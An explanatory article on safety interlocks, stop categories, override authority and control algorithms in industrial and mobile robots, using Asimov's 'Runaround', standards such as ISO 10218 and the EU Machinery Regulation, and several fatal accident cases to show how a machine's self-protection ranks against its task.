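# Safety interlocks and override authority in autonomous robots, and when a robot's self-protection should yield to its task

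## What a robot protects, and who can switch the protection off

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements to carry out a task that someone has set. Its controller has to avoid injuring people, damaging the surroundings and wrecking the machine, while still finishing the job. These goals often conflict, so designers rank them in advance and build the ranking into hardware and software. A safety interlock automatically prevents a machine from starting or continuing to move unless a condition holds, such as the gate around a factory arm being closed. An override is an authorised, designed-in way to suspend a protective function temporarily, and whoever may use it has override authority over that function. Some protective functions, such as limits on motor temperature, torque, tilt or battery drain, protect only the machine itself. Designers have to decide how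 strictly a robot should keep to these self-protection limits when they interfere with its task.

The best-known ranking of such demands comes from fiction, in the Three Laws of Robotics that Asimov (1942) set out in *Runaround*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second. As written, the laws form a strict priority, meaning that a robot follows a lower law only as far as doing so doesn't compromise a higher one. A robot ordered into danger must therefore go, and can at most protect itself by choosing a less damaging path.

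The robot in the story instead gets stuck circling its target. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps the sun from killing them. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a pool seventeen miles away, but five hours later, position plots show it still circling the pool. Powell traces this to a conflict between the Laws, which act as opposing "potentials" in the robot's brain. Because Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law, which covers self-protection. Donovan had given the order casually, which weakened the pull of the Second Law, which covers obedience. Carbon monoxide seeping out near the pool corrodes iron, so the danger grows as the robot approaches. Speedy stays at the distance where the push away from the pool equals the pull toward it.

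A toy calculation with invented numbers gives the radius of the circle. Let P be the pull of the order, S the strength of the self-protection rule, G the amount of gas, and r the robot's distance in metres from the middle of the pool. Let the push away from the pool be S × G / r, which grows as the robot gets closer. Push and pull are equal at r = S × G / P. If the pool's radius is 50 metres, the robot reaches the selenium when this value of r is less than 50.

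| Situation | P | S | G | Balance point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot, ordinary order | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 m: fetches it |
| Ordinary robot, casual order | 25 | 1 | 1,000 | 40 m: fetches it |
| Strengthened Third Law, ordinary order | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 40 m: fetches it |
| Strengthened Third Law, casual order | 25 | 2 | 1,000 | 80 m: circles |
| The same, with twice the gas | 25 | 2 | 2,000 | 160 m: circles further out |
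| Strengthened Third Law, urgent order | 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 20 m: fetches it |

At 100 metres, the push on the circling robot is 20 and the pull is 25, so it moves in. At 60 metres the push is 33, so it backs off. The balance fixes only the distance, so the robot can still move sideways along the ring. With these numbers, neither change alone would have trapped it. The fifth row shows the engineers' first attempt. They throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy retreats, then drifts back as the gas clears.

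This is a weighted ranking, in which enough of a lower demand outweighs a higher one. The order of the Laws stayed the same, but a manufacturer had raised the weight of the Third and a man's tone of voice had lowered the weight of the Second, so near the pool the Third outweighed the Second. Powell breaks the deadlock by walking into the sun until he is about to die, which brings in the First Law. In Asimov's telling, the First Law is also a potential, only a far larger one, and Powell is not sure beforehand that his plan will work.

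The strengthened Third Law is hard to call a plain blunder, though, because few owners would want such an expensive robot to corrode itself on a routine errand. Donovan described just such an errand, and the ranking failed partly because he never told the robot that two men would die without the selenium, which would have settled the conflict.

A smaller detail in the story is closer to real engineering. The station has some older robots that will not move without a human rider, an interlock their makers added to reassure a nervous public. When Powell is collapsing in the heat, the robot he had been riding walks toward him without a rider and ignores his order to stop. Protecting a person overrides the interlock, and no human has the authority to reinstate it.

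### People, surroundings and machine

Asimov's Laws protect people and the robot, but nothing else. The main safety standards are narrower still. ISO 12100, the general standard on assessing and reducing the risks of machines, excludes damage to domestic animals, property or the environment, according to the scope statement in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025). A draft revision published by BSI, the British standards body, keeps the exclusion, with a note that the same method would work equally well for those other risks. Similarly, "harm" in the car-electronics standard ISO 26262 always means injury or damage to the health of persons, according to *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021).

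So a robot can be "safe" as the standards define it and still destroy a shelf or itself. The standards cover a cap on motor temperature only if the hot motor might burn someone or let a load fall. This distinction is easy to miss because one sensor often helps protect people, property and the robot. A high torque reading at an arm's elbow may mean that the arm is pressing on a person, bending a fixture or overloading its own gearbox. A designer who sets a single threshold for all three unintentionally ranks their importance.

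### The layers, from the bottom up

Most robots have several layers of protection, and the lowest is mechanical. A steel block stops a joint from moving too far, whatever the software commands. On many arms, a spring closes the brake unless electric current holds it open, so the brake engages if the power fails. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, defines a limiting device as one that stops all robot motion and is independent of the control program and the application programs. The next layer is the drive limits, which cap current, temperature and speed through the electronics that feed each motor. Most of these limits protect the robot itself.

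The safety-rated functions are the layer above the drives. They monitor the robot's speed, force and position and the space it moves in. Engineers keep their circuits and software separate from the rest and hold them to a higher standard of reliability. These functions can trigger a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a laser scanner sets off automatically. Work can resume once the cause has cleared. The motion controller, one layer up, turns a desired path into commands for each joint many times a second, and a designer can write a ranking of demands into its equations. The task planner decides what to do next, and may be a fixed program, a search algorithm or a language model. The human operator, at the top, sets the task and selects the operating mode.

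When layers conflict, the lower one generally takes precedence. Suppose the planner requests a part from the far side of a work cell, and the motion controller computes a sweep at 1.5 metres per second. If a person then steps into the scanner's field, the safety function limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second and stops it if its measured speed exceeds that. The planner cannot raise this limit, even if the task requires the faster sweep.

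The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes this arrangement law. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings where that could create a hazard. The ban explicitly covers a machine's learning phase. Machines whose behaviour evolves must also stay within their defined task and movement space. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. An amendment in force since July 2026 makes it the main source of technical rules for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

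An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers by hand to avert or limit danger. The person is at the top of the stack, but the button acts near the bottom. The European Union requires it to work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must only permit a restart, not cause one, and stop controls in general take priority over start controls. By design, almost anyone within reach may stop the machine, but very few people may override a safeguard to keep it running.

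### Three ways to stop

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists three kinds of stop, taken from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings the robot to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop, the crudest kind, cuts power to the motors. Each axis would keep turning by inertia, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment and stop it by friction, as Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* describes. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The arm can then hit a fixture it would otherwise have missed. Every category 0 stop made to protect people also wears the robot's brakes, and Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises using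 this kind of stop only when it is unavoidable, because it may shorten the robot's life.

Universal Robots reserves the Category 0 stop for cases where the arm has exceeded a safety limit or the safety-related parts of the control system have a fault. In those cases there is little reason to trust the controller to steer the arm to a halt. A Category 1 stop relies on the controller to keep the arm on its path while it brakes. A Category 2 stop relies on the controller indefinitely, because the arm stays powered and can move again, so something has to keep checking that it does not. OSHA describes this as a monitored standstill. Any movement during it causes an immediate stop. Keeping the power on lets the robot resume sooner and reduces wear on its contactors, the heavy switches that cut the power.

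All three categories are based on the assumption that a motionless robot is harmless, which is usually right for an arm bolted to a factory floor. A broader concept is the safe state, the condition a machine falls back to when something goes wrong. Stolte and colleagues define it as a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. In their scheme, a fail-safe system gives up its function when a fault occurs and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A fail-operational system continues with at least its normal performance. A fail-degraded system falls between the two and continues with reduced performance, like a car engine in limp-home mode. Other authors use the terms more loosely, and some count degraded operation as fail-operational.

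These labels apply to a particular fault in a particular part. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car steered only by electric motors, with two motors, A and B, on the steering rack. Motor A develops a fault and goes limp, which makes it fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if B can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if B falls somewhat short but the car can still drive safely. Without B, going limp would not have been a safe state. A component may shut itself down to avoid harm only if something else can take over its work, or if nobody needs that work at the time.

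### Override, bypass and muting

Every protective function sometimes gets in the way of the work, and there are several ways to suspend one, including muting, which is automatic. *Functional safety*, an article by the industrial sensor maker SICK, quotes the standard ISO 13849, which defines muting as a "temporary automatic suspension" of a safety function by the safety-related parts of the control system. The article's example is a light curtain, a row of beams that detects people, across the entrance to a pallet-handling machine. When a full pallet arrives, the control system has to recognise it and suspend the curtain to let it through, so safety depends on how well the system can tell a pallet from a person.

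An override requires a person to act, for example when a pallet stalls halfway through a light curtain and a worker has to move the machine while the beams are still broken. In SICK's *Override*, the worker does this with a control switch that may work only while at least one muting sensor is active, and the permission ends after a correct muting sequence or a preset time. SEW-Eurodrive's *Muting safe process output data (muting F-PO)* describes a similar function for motor drives, which the company calls muting but which is an override when a person starts it from a keypad. It suppresses the fault responses of all the drive's safety sub-functions but leaves a safe input that can still cut the motor's torque. The function switches itself off after a period that the user sets between 1 and 60 minutes. The request from every source that activated it must then end before anyone can activate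 it again, so a jammed button cannot keep it running.

A bypass defeats a protective function without authority or outside its design. For example, someone might tape a magnet over a gate switch so that the gate always reads as closed. Usage of this term varies too. SICK's *Bypass* applies it to a legitimate manual suspension during setup, provided other measures protect people in the meantime. That condition matters more than the term, because a well-designed override, unlike the magnet, replaces the protection it removes.

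When a machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, European Union rules require other protections in its place. The mode selector must disable all other modes, allow hazardous movement only while the operator keeps operating a control and only in reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anyone from setting off such a movement by disturbing a sensor. Similar protections apply when a worker teaches a robot arm its path from inside the fence. OSHA describes a handheld three-position switch that lets the arm move only while the worker holds the middle position. The arm stops if the worker lets go or clenches the hand in fright, and it moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

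A machine's self-protection can be harder to switch off than its other protections, even though the Three Laws rank it last. In the control of subsea oil and gas equipment, OPC Foundation's *Interlocks* separates interlocks that belong to a particular project's process, often set by the customer or a regulator, from those the equipment's vendor adds to protect the subsea system itself. An operator with a high enough access level may be able to override an interlock, but typically not one of the vendor's, presumably because a ruined valve on the seabed is very expensive to replace.

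That leaves three questions about any robot: what takes priority over what, who may change that order, and when self-protection yields. For a fenced factory arm, law and standards largely answer the first two where people are at risk. They cover the third much less because wear and damage to the machine mostly fall outside their scope, so the manufacturer or owner has to decide how much of either to accept to finish a task.

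## Factory robots: protective stops that the task cannot overrule

Protecting people from an industrial arm in a fenced cell is fairly easy, because the arm is bolted down and most people stay outside the fence. The main standard for such arms is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the arm as sold. Part 2 covers the finished cell, including its gripper, fence and sensors, and now runs to over 250 pages, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. ISO (2025) wrote the series for workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, so the rules can rely on training that passers-by can't be expected to have.

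Suppose an arm is loading castings into a press when a worker walks in through an opening monitored by a laser scanner. The scanner signals the arm's safety controller, which triggers a protective stop. The task program cannot block or delay it, even if the arm is half a second from releasing the casting. On a Universal Robots arm this is a category 2 stop, so the arm brakes along its path and keeps its power. The signals to the tool don't change, so the gripper keeps hold of the casting. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives the purpose of this stop as protecting people from injury, not protecting the robot, equipment or products. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, by contrast, describes an arm that can use any of the three stop categories for a protective stop, but only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop.

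The scanner has to detect the worker far enough away for the arm to stop in time. In an invented example, the system needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm, moving towards the worker at 1.5 metres per second, needs another 0.5 seconds to brake. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres in those 0.6 seconds. The arm covers 0.15 metres before it starts to brake and about 0.38 metres while braking. The scanner must therefore detect the worker about 1.5 metres from the arm, plus a margin for sensor error and an outstretched hand. If the arm were moving at 0.25 metres per second and could brake in 0.1 seconds, the distance before the margin would be 0.36 metres. Universal Robots lets the cell's designer fix this detection distance in advance by limiting the arm's stopping time and stopping distance. The arm then slows down whenever it would otherwise exceed either limit.

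Restarting a robot safely is harder than stopping it. The European Union requires a deliberate action on a control to restart a machine after any stoppage, except in automatic mode when an automatic restart creates no hazard. A sensor that covers only a doorway cannot detect a worker who has already walked past it, so safety depends on whoever presses the reset button knowing that the cell is empty. European rules therefore require that an operator at each control position can make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get out. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a death on 2 December 2024, when entrance sensors stopped a robot as an 18-year-old worker went in to clean a sensor. A coworker at the control panel, unaware that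 anyone was inside, reset the machine, and the robot killed the worker.

### How reliable a stop has to be

Any of these functions can fail, and engineers grade their reliability with performance levels, from PL a, the weakest, to PL e. The grade depends mainly on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, but also on the structure of the circuit. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it, as when an emergency-stop button stops working without warning. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* explains that a cut wire in the emergency-stop circuit of one of its arms triggers a category 0 stop, which makes that fault harmless.

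PL c allows between one and three dangerous failures per million hours, and PL d between 0.1 and one. The highest permitted rate is about one failure in 38 years of continuous running for PL c and one in 114 years for PL d. Universal Robots puts the rate for each of its safety functions below 0.18 per million hours, or at most about one failure in 630 years. A fleet of 630 such arms running continuously would average up to one dangerous failure a year per function.

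These rates add up along the chain from sensor to motor, so a designer can't ensure that a cell meets PL d just by buying parts that do. If a scanner contributes 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours, a separate safety controller 0.4 and the arm 0.18, each part falls within PL d on its own, but the total is 1.08, which is only PL c.

The previous edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for almost every safety function, along with a circuit in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition of Part 2 sets a separate default for each function, such as PL d for a protective stop, the enabling switch and the speed limit for manual work, and PL c for an emergency stop. Designers may depart from these defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions notes that a new class of very weak robots usually needs only PL b.

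The standard grades the emergency stop lower than the protective stop, probably because nobody is supposed to depend on the emergency stop. Universal Robots warns against using it as a safeguard because it works only if a person presses it, and European rules treat it as a backup to other measures. A worker who walks into a cell forty times a day relies on the scanner each time, and if the scanner fails, the next visit may be fatal. A broken emergency-stop button matters only on the rare occasion when something else has already gone wrong and someone is close enough to press it. In practice, the standard's default grades are minimums. Doosan Robotics, for example, rates the emergency stop on its arm at PL e and the protective stop at PL d, the reverse of the standard's order.

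The new edition also requires a safe "normal stop" for routine situations such as the end of a shift, partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop at those times.

### Who may set a protection aside

Technicians sometimes have to stand next to a live arm to teach it a path or find out why it keeps dropping parts. Selecting manual mode can replace the scanner's stop with the three-position enabling switch and the limit of 250 millimetres per second. On a Universal Robots arm, the owner can confine the scanner's stop to automatic mode only if an enabling switch is connected. Moving the switch out of its middle position triggers the same category 2 stop as the scanner. If several people are in the cell, each can hold a switch, and the arm moves only while every switch is in the middle position.

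The technician also needs to know that nobody outside can start the arm. A single point of control is meant to guarantee this, and Part 1 has a separate clause on it. European rules require more generally that when a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for their stop controls.

On a Universal Robots arm, the person holding the teach pendant, a handheld control unit, can use a slider to raise the speed above the limit of 250 millimetres per second. The next press of the enabling switch restores the limit, so the higher speed doesn't carry over to the next user. Universal Robots recommends a physical switch for changing modes. Without one, people change the mode on a screen, and the owner decides whether that requires a password. Muting, such as automatically suspending a light curtain to let a pallet through, needs no one's permission at the time because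 the designer has already authorised it.

| Protection on a Universal Robots arm | Who can set it aside or change it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop triggered by a scanner | A technician who selects manual mode, if the owner has allowed it | Enabling switch, starting speed of 250 mm/s, emergency stop |
| Starting speed of 250 mm/s | The person with the pendant, until the next press of the switch | Enabling switch, emergency stop |
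| Limits on force, speed and space | Whoever configures the cell's safety settings | Emergency stop, internal torque limit |
| Internal torque limit of each joint | Nobody at the factory | All other protections |
| Emergency stop | Nobody | All other protections |

The task program has no authority over any of these.

### Limits for people and limits for the arm

Universal Robots lets the designer of a robot cell adjust the limits that protect people, but locks one that protects the machine. The designer can set the safety-rated limits on the position and speed of each joint, the speed of the tool and elbow, and the arm's force, momentum and power, and can even disable the limit on the wrist's clamping torque. The internal torque limit on each joint is set at the factory, and users cannot change it. Exceeding it causes a category 0 stop.

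How much force is safe depends on the job. Under ISO 10218, the limits for contact between a robot and a person differ between a hand that the robot traps and an upper arm that it pushes away. They cap pressure as well as force, because a sharp workpiece can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. Only the cell's designer knows which of these conditions applies. The manufacturer knows best how much torque a gearbox can take, because that depends on the gearbox itself.

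Universal Robots does not label any of these limits as solely for protecting the machine. The internal torque limit comes closest, but it also limits how hard a joint can press on a person. Most settings that protect only the machine are part of the ordinary task program. For example, one programmer can choose gentler accelerations to reduce gear wear, and the next can undo that without changing a safety function. The company's safety system neither protects nor monitors the tool, so an owner can wear out a gripper to meet a deadline without overriding any safety function.

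### A closed gate with a person inside

A gate interlock detects whether a gate is closed, and the control system treats a closed gate as a sign that the cell is empty. Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a summary of a state investigation, describes the death of someone who was inside a cell while its gate was closed.

The weld line had three cells in a row. A robot in Cell 1 placed parts in a fixture in Cell 2, four robots in Cell 2 welded them, and a robot in Cell 3 took them out. Sliding doors between the cells dropped to let the robots reach through. Each cell also had an interlocked gate for people, and a technician was supposed to open the gate and put a personal lock on it before going in. The door programming was meant to keep the Cell 1 and Cell 3 robots from being in Cell 2 at the same time.

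A 57-year-old maintenance technician entered Cell 3 through its gate to fix a problem with the robot there. She took the robot's pendant with her and apparently stepped over the lowered door into Cell 2. The gates of Cells 1 and 2 stayed closed, with their interlocks in place. While she worked on Cell 3's robot, the robot from Cell 1 reached into Cell 2 with a part and crushed her head against the fixture.

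The interlock on Cell 2 did not cover the way the worker came in, though no one had tampered with it. The designers had provided the sliding doors for robots, and a person could step over them. Her pendant did not protect her because it was for Cell 3's robot, and a different robot killed her. The door programming also failed to keep the two robots apart, but the investigation summary does not establish why. Michigan's safety agency issued one serious citation, for the failure to lock out the robots. The details match a July 2015 death at a car-parts plant in Ionia, for which regulators proposed a $7,000 fine, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*.

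MIFACE's *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot* describes a similar gap in a 2001 death at a plastics factory. Opening the machine's gate would have stopped the robot, but the victim had climbed on top of the machine, where no safeguard would stop it. Employers tend to respond to such cases with training and discipline, which seems inadequate where the official way in is the inconvenient one. At a fish processor in Shetland, a forklift had damaged an interlocked gate and made it hard to open, so senior staff regularly lifted out a loose fence panel to clear blockages. In October 2024, a supervisor who had entered this way set off a sensor and restarted the machine, a palletiser, which struck him repeatedly until a colleague hit the emergency stop. He survived with multiple fractures and two collapsed lungs. A court fined the company £420,000 plus a £31,500 surcharge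 in August 2026, according to HSE's *Six-figure fine for fish processing company after supervisor suffered life-threatening injuries*.

### Freeing someone the arm is holding

A stopped arm can still hold a person against a fixture. When a Universal Robots arm reaches its force limit, the ordinary controller backs it off to its earlier position, but the safety function guarantees only that the arm will stop. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a 1984 death at a die-casting plant in which a robot stalled against a man's chest and kept pressing. Coworkers struggled with the pendant, then fetched another from a different robot before a manager could free him.

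Once an arm has passed one of its own limits, every position on the way back also violates the limit, so manufacturers provide special ways of moving it. Universal Robots' *User Manual UR20* (2024) lists three under emergency events. Recovery mode runs no programs but lets a person steer the arm back inside its limits. Backdrive lets a person move chosen joints by hand. If the arm has no drive power, a person can force it to move.

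These overrides are only useful if someone nearby can use them. In Michigan State University's *Case 135*, a robot arm pinned a foreman between the two halves of a press. Backing the robot off with the pendant required a code that only the foreman knew on that shift. A coworker put the robot in manual mode, and everyone waited for someone from another shift to arrive. In the university's *Case 318*, coworkers could not move the robot with its pendant and had to unbolt a parts rack from the floor to get a technician out.

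Requiring a code makes sense to prevent someone from starting the arm by mistake. Restricting who may move an arm off a trapped person may also be justified, since a push in the wrong direction could crush them further. But the code in Case 135 locked out everyone who was there to help. On every shift, someone other than the person most likely to be inside the cell should know how to release the arm.

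### Warehouse robots: halting or slowing down

MiR's *Safety functions overview* describes how a warehouse robot uses its onboard scanners to decide when to stop and restart. The safety system selects a protective field, an area around the robot that must stay clear, according to the robot's speed and state. If the scanners detect an unexpected object inside the field, the robot makes a protective stop. It resumes on its own once the field has been clear for two seconds. A fenced arm often can't restart automatically without risk, because someone may still be inside the cell when the doorway is clear. The mobile robot's scanners cover the area it is about to drive into, so a clear field is much better evidence that nobody is in the way.

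The stop has only two states, run and halt, which makes it easy to test but can delay work in a busy aisle. Suppose the protective field extends 2 metres ahead at full speed and 0.6 metres at a crawl, and someone is picking stock 1.2 metres ahead, slightly to one side of the robot's path. At full speed the robot stops and waits until the person leaves. If its navigation software had slowed it to a crawl in time, the smaller field would have stayed clear and the robot could have edged past. The software cannot overrule the stop, but it can avoid triggering one by slowing the robot early. This should reduce nuisance activations, in which a robot stops although nobody is in danger.

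It also keeps the robot moving near people and makes safety depend on choosing the right field. If the system selected the field meant for crawling speed while the robot was moving at full speed, the robot would detect people too late. MiR therefore rates field selection at PL d, the same level as the detection of people. Even with the correct field, the robot is guaranteed to stop in time only if the load, its balance and the floor's grip are within specification.

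Some tasks require the robot to mute its protective fields altogether. While they are muted, it may not exceed 0.3 metres per second. If either drive wheel goes faster, the robot makes a category 0 stop, and this time a person has to press a button to restart it.

Fixed arms can slow down in stages too. Part 2 of ISO 10218 includes speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm's permitted speed depends on how far away a person is. A Universal Robots arm can switch to a stricter set of limits within half a second of a signal from an outer sensor zone, and then stop if the person comes closer.

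### What European law will ask of autonomous machines

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Lawmakers first printed the date as 14 January and corrected it within days, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. The older Machinery Directive applies until then, and the EU recognised the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 under that directive in September 2026. The amendment of July 2026 kept the regulation's start date but requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machines, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP cautions that the effect of these requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

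The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can ensure its own essential safety functions within its working area without constant interaction with an operator. It must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. This goes further than ISO 12100, which does not cover harm to animals. Machines whose behaviour evolves must also be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that the data remain available for a year.

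A human supervisor watches such a machine remotely and may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must alert the supervisor to danger, which fits a separate rule against work that demands long periods of concentrated monitoring. Its control system must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor orders an action. If a robot has stopped for a pedestrian, the supervisor therefore cannot order it to drive on.

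The machine must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function is active. The supervisor's commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Read literally, this rule applies even to the stop command, so a supervisor whose camera feed had failed could not halt the machine remotely. The drafters were probably thinking of starting and moving, since elsewhere the regulation gives stop controls priority over start controls.

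## How an arm's controller ranks limits, obstacles and the task

A protective stop is a crude way to resolve a conflict, because the task makes no progress until the stop ends. Most conflicts don't lead to a stop, because the motion controller recalculates each joint's movement up to a thousand times a second and can often keep the arm within its limits while it works.

Suppose an arm with seven joints has to reach past a post to pick up a cup. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of its hand, so the arm has one more joint than the job needs, and engineers call it redundant. A human arm is also redundant, which is why someone with a palm flat on a table can still swing the elbow. The controller can use this spare movement to carry the elbow around the post while the hand goes straight to the cup. If the elbow can't clear the post that way, the controller has to either move the hand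 off its path or relax a limit, and which it does depends on how the designer ranked the task and the limits.

### Using the spare joint

Null-space projection gives a lower-ranked task only the movement that leaves the higher-ranked one undisturbed. Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, give the joint speeds q̇ in essentially this form:

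q̇ = J⁺v + (I − J⁺J)q̇₀

Here v is the hand velocity that the task requires, and q̇₀ is the set of joint speeds that would serve the lower-priority task. The matrix J converts joint speeds into hand velocity, and J⁺ converts back. The part in brackets removes from q̇₀ everything that would move the hand.

An invented machine with two motors illustrates the arithmetic. A carriage, standing in for the elbow, runs along a rail, and a slide on the carriage moves the hand along the same line, so the hand's speed is the sum of the two motors' speeds. The hand should move forward at 0.2 m/s while the carriage backs away from a post at 0.3 m/s. For the hand alone, the formula gives each motor 0.1 m/s. The projection then turns the carriage's −0.3 m/s into −0.15 for the carriage and +0.15 for the slide, which cancel out at the hand. The totals are −0.05 m/s for the carriage and 0.25 m/s for the slide,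 so the hand moves at the required speed but the carriage retreats far too slowly. *Improving Redundancy Availability* (2020) sets out a fuller formula that first calculates how far the lower-priority task still falls short. It gives −0.3 m/s for the carriage and 0.5 m/s for the slide, so both the hand and the carriage move at the required speeds.

*Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach* (2025) explains that each task uses up as many of the robot's degrees of freedom as it has dimensions, and that once none are left, lower-priority tasks have no effect. In a seven-joint arm, controlling the hand's position and orientation uses six degrees of freedom. A rule about the elbow's height uses the seventh, leaving none for a third task.

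The robot's own condition often has this lower priority. According to *Redundancy Resolution at Position Level* (2022), the higher task is usually the hand's job, while the lower one often improves the robot's posture or dynamics. A typical example is steering each joint towards the middle of its range. This mild self-protection does not interfere with the task, but the arm drops it whenever the task needs the movement.

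Null-space projection suits instructions such as "move at this speed" better than limits such as "stay below this speed", because a limit matters only some of the time. The controller has to switch each limit in and out of the ranking, and *CASCLIK* (2019) notes that every combination creates a separate mode, so ten limits produce 1,024 modes. If noise or a disturbance pushes the robot past a limit, the controller may keep moving it parallel to the boundary instead of bringing it back.

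### A chain of optimisations

Hierarchical quadratic programming handles limits directly. A quadratic program finds the command that minimizes a squared error subject to a list of constraints. Every command must meet the hard constraints, but a command can violate a soft constraint at a penalty. Engineers call the amount of violation the slack.

Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, describe a chain of such programs. It starts from a base set, S₀, of all the commands that meet the hard constraints. At level k, the controller searches the commands that the earlier levels have left and minimises

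‖Aₖu − bₖ‖² + ρₖδₖ², subject to Cₖu ≥ dₖ − δₖ

The first term is the error in that level's task, δₖ is the slack in its soft constraint, and ρₖ sets the penalty on slack. Once a level is solved, later levels must reproduce the same value of Aₖu and may not relax the constraint any further, so the set of available commands can only shrink.

Suppose the slide in the two-motor machine has a top speed of 0.3 m/s, and this limit goes into S₀. The two tasks can no longer both succeed, so the ranking determines which one falls short.

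| Ranking | Carriage | Slide | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand first, then carriage | −0.1 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Carriage first, then hand | −0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0 |
| Both in one program, equal weights | −0.2 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

The top two rows use strict priorities, like the "rulebooks" of ranked traffic rules that some researchers have proposed for driverless cars. The third uses a weighted ranking, in which each task loses some speed. The slide's limit holds in every row because it ranks above both tasks.

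### Limiting how fast a margin may shrink

A rule against touching the post is useless if it takes effect on contact, because a moving arm needs time to stop. A control barrier function makes the controller act earlier. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, and the controller has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

h is allowed to shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all when it is zero. The controller leaves the task's command unchanged if it satisfies this condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does.

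Suppose a robot is told to drive at 0.5 m/s towards a wall and to keep a margin of 0.2 m. Let h be the distance left before the margin and set γ to 2 per second. Since h shrinks at the robot's speed u, the condition becomes u ≤ 2h. The robot starts to slow at h = 0.25 m, which is 0.45 m from the wall. One second later it is 3.4 cm from the margin, and after another second less than half a centimetre. It keeps approaching the margin but never enters it. If a gust or a slipping wheel pushed it 5 cm into the margin, the same condition would require it to reverse at 0.1 m/s or faster.

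Now make the limit soft. The controller minimises

(u − 0.5)² + p·s², subject to u ≤ 2h + s and s ≥ 0

where s is the slack and p its price. Once the limit takes effect, s equals u − 2h, and the best speed works out as u = (0.5 + 2ph)/(1 + p). The robot therefore comes to rest where h = −0.25/p, inside the margin.

| Limit | Speed on reaching the margin | Result with an order for 0.5 m/s | Result with an order for 1 m/s |
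|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | Stops at the margin | Stops at the margin |
| Soft, p = 9 | 0.05 m/s | Stops 2.8 cm inside | Stops 5.6 cm inside |
| Soft, p = 1 | 0.25 m/s | Hits the wall at 0.05 m/s | Hits the wall at 0.3 m/s |

The second column is for an order of 0.5 m/s. With p = 1, the robot would need 25 cm to stop, but the margin is only 20 cm deep. The last column shows the same weakness as the weighted Laws in "Runaround": a more forceful order pushes the robot deeper into danger, whereas under the hard limit it doesn't change the result.

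The robot in this example didn't need to relax the limit, because it could have met it by stopping. The slack arose only because the limit and the task shared one program. In a chain, the controller could minimise s at the first level and the error in speed at the second. It would then find s = 0 and behave exactly as under the hard limit, but could still relax the limit in a real emergency. So a designer can safely make a limit soft, as long as the controller doesn't trade violations of the limit against performance of the task.

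### Where the limits usually sit

Some limits need a barrier and others only a cap, depending on what the controller commands, as Morton and Pavone tabulate for robot arms. When the controller sends joint speeds, a cap is enough for speed, but joint angles and distances to obstacles need barriers. When it sends torques, a cap is enough only for torque. Joint speed then needs a barrier, and angles and distances need two-stage barriers, because torque changes acceleration first, then speed, then position. In simulation, Morton and Pavone enforced 168 such conditions on one arm at more than 1,000 updates a second.

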